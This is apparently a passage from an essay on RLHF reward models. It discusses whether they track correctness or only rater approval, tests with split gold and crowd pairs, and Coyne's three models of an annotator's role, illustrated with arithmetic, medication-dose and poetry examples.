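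Even a feature that is easy to interpret needs testing. If a feature responds to careful step-by-step working, raising it may raise the score whether or not the steps are valid. *RewardExplainer* (2026) checks its explanations by adding the described behaviour to one answer, removing it from another, and rescoring both. A similar test for correctness would correct one mistake in a wrong answer, introduce one into a right answer, and check that the score rises after the correction and falls after the added mistake.

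### Agreeing with gold more often than the raters did

A reward model can match gold labels more often than its raters did, because the raters' random errors cancel out in training. A model that predicts the majority's choice gets this benefit even if it has learned only what raters approve of.

The base model may also supply knowledge that the raters lacked. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) recorded the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as it solved problems from MATH. A linear classifier could tell from these activations whether a solution was correct with about 80% accuracy. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports similar results for models trained to reason, and the results were better for larger models. The AUC for a 32-billion-parameter model was above 0.9 on problems from the AIME competition.

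Some of this accuracy may come from recognising hard problems, on which any solution is likely to be wrong. That wouldn't help a reward model choose between two solutions to the same problem. Still, Skywork's strongest reward model on mathematics in *RewardBench 2* started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. If the starting model already represents correctness, even imperfectly, preference training only has to connect that representation to the score. Raters who choose correctly on easy problems could create that connection, and it might then carry over to problems the raters couldn't have judged.

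A reward model that has learned correctness, or something close to it, would agree with the gold labels on split pairs, where gold and crowd labels disagree. A high gold score doesn't show that a model has learned correctness, because a model that tracks approval gets the same score wherever approved answers are correct. Agreement with gold on split pairs is better evidence, but style can produce that too. On the short programming tasks in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, the shorter program was usually the correct one. A reward model overcorrected for length could therefore match gold more often than a crowd that liked long programs, without assessing whether the code was correct. Only split pairs whose two answers are similar in style would rule that out.

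### Whether a crowd label can be wrong

The argument so far has assumed that the gold label is right and the crowd can be mistaken. Whether that holds depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, each with its own standard for a bad label.

- On the extension model, raters judge on the developers' behalf and try to choose as the developers would. A label is wrong if the developers would have chosen the other answer. Coyne puts InstructGPT here, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.
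- On the evidence model, raters provide information about something independent of them. If it is a fact, a label is wrong when it conflicts with the fact, and raters need relevant knowledge. If it is what a community believes or prefers, a sincere vote isn't wrong, but an unrepresentative group of voters can give a wrong picture of the community.
- On the authority model, a representative group has the standing to decide, somewhat like a small legislature. No outside answer can overrule its choice, but the group can lack standing if it doesn't represent the public.

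Suppose a short solution to 17 × 23 reaches 391 and a neatly laid out one reaches 381. The product is 391, so the evidence model applies and a vote for 381 is wrong. The extension model gives the same result if the developers want correct arithmetic. Authority has no role here, because no group can decide that the product is 381. If both solutions reached 391 and differed only in clarity, the arithmetic would no longer determine which is better, and a vote for either could be reasonable.

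In the medical pair, the parent's question about paracetamol has a warm answer that doubles the dose and a bare answer that gives it correctly. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of the evidence model, arguing that the developers know no more about it than the annotators. That argument supports using clinicians as annotators, but it gives less reason to trust crowd raters, whose votes are weak evidence about a dose.

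More crowd votes could make the label worse. A majority is more reliable than one voter only if each voter is right more than half the time. If each of five voters has a 70% chance of choosing the warm answer with the wrong dose, the majority chooses it 84% of the time.

Other parts of a medical answer are partly matters of judgment. The surgeons and family doctors who disagreed about exhaustive answers, for example, differed over how much caution is worth its drawbacks, and the public might reasonably have a say in that. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with suitable raters and instructions. For the paracetamol pair, clinicians would judge the dose and parents could judge whether the explanation was clear. A single overall label combines these judgments and may be right about only one of them.

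Instructions often don't make clear which role raters have. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor could take this to mean applying company policy, personal judgment or community standards. If raters interpret it differently, their labels mix several standards, and a reward model trained on them doesn't predict approval by any single one.

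No fact decides which of two poems about autumn is better. Coyne assigns questions of style to the extension model, because developers have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. On that view, a rater's choice is wrong only if it departs from the style the developers want. A user who asks for a poem may care more about what readers enjoy, in which case votes are evidence of readers' preferences. Trained and general readers disagreed strongly about AI-written fiction, but neither group was wrong about its own taste. An expert's choice is a gold label for a poem only if the developer has decided that the model should write for readers like that expert.

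If 60 readers in 100 prefer one of the poems, Coyne thinks the label should record that split instead of a single winner. Training on the majority label alone discards the votes of the other 40 readers, none of whom made a mistake.
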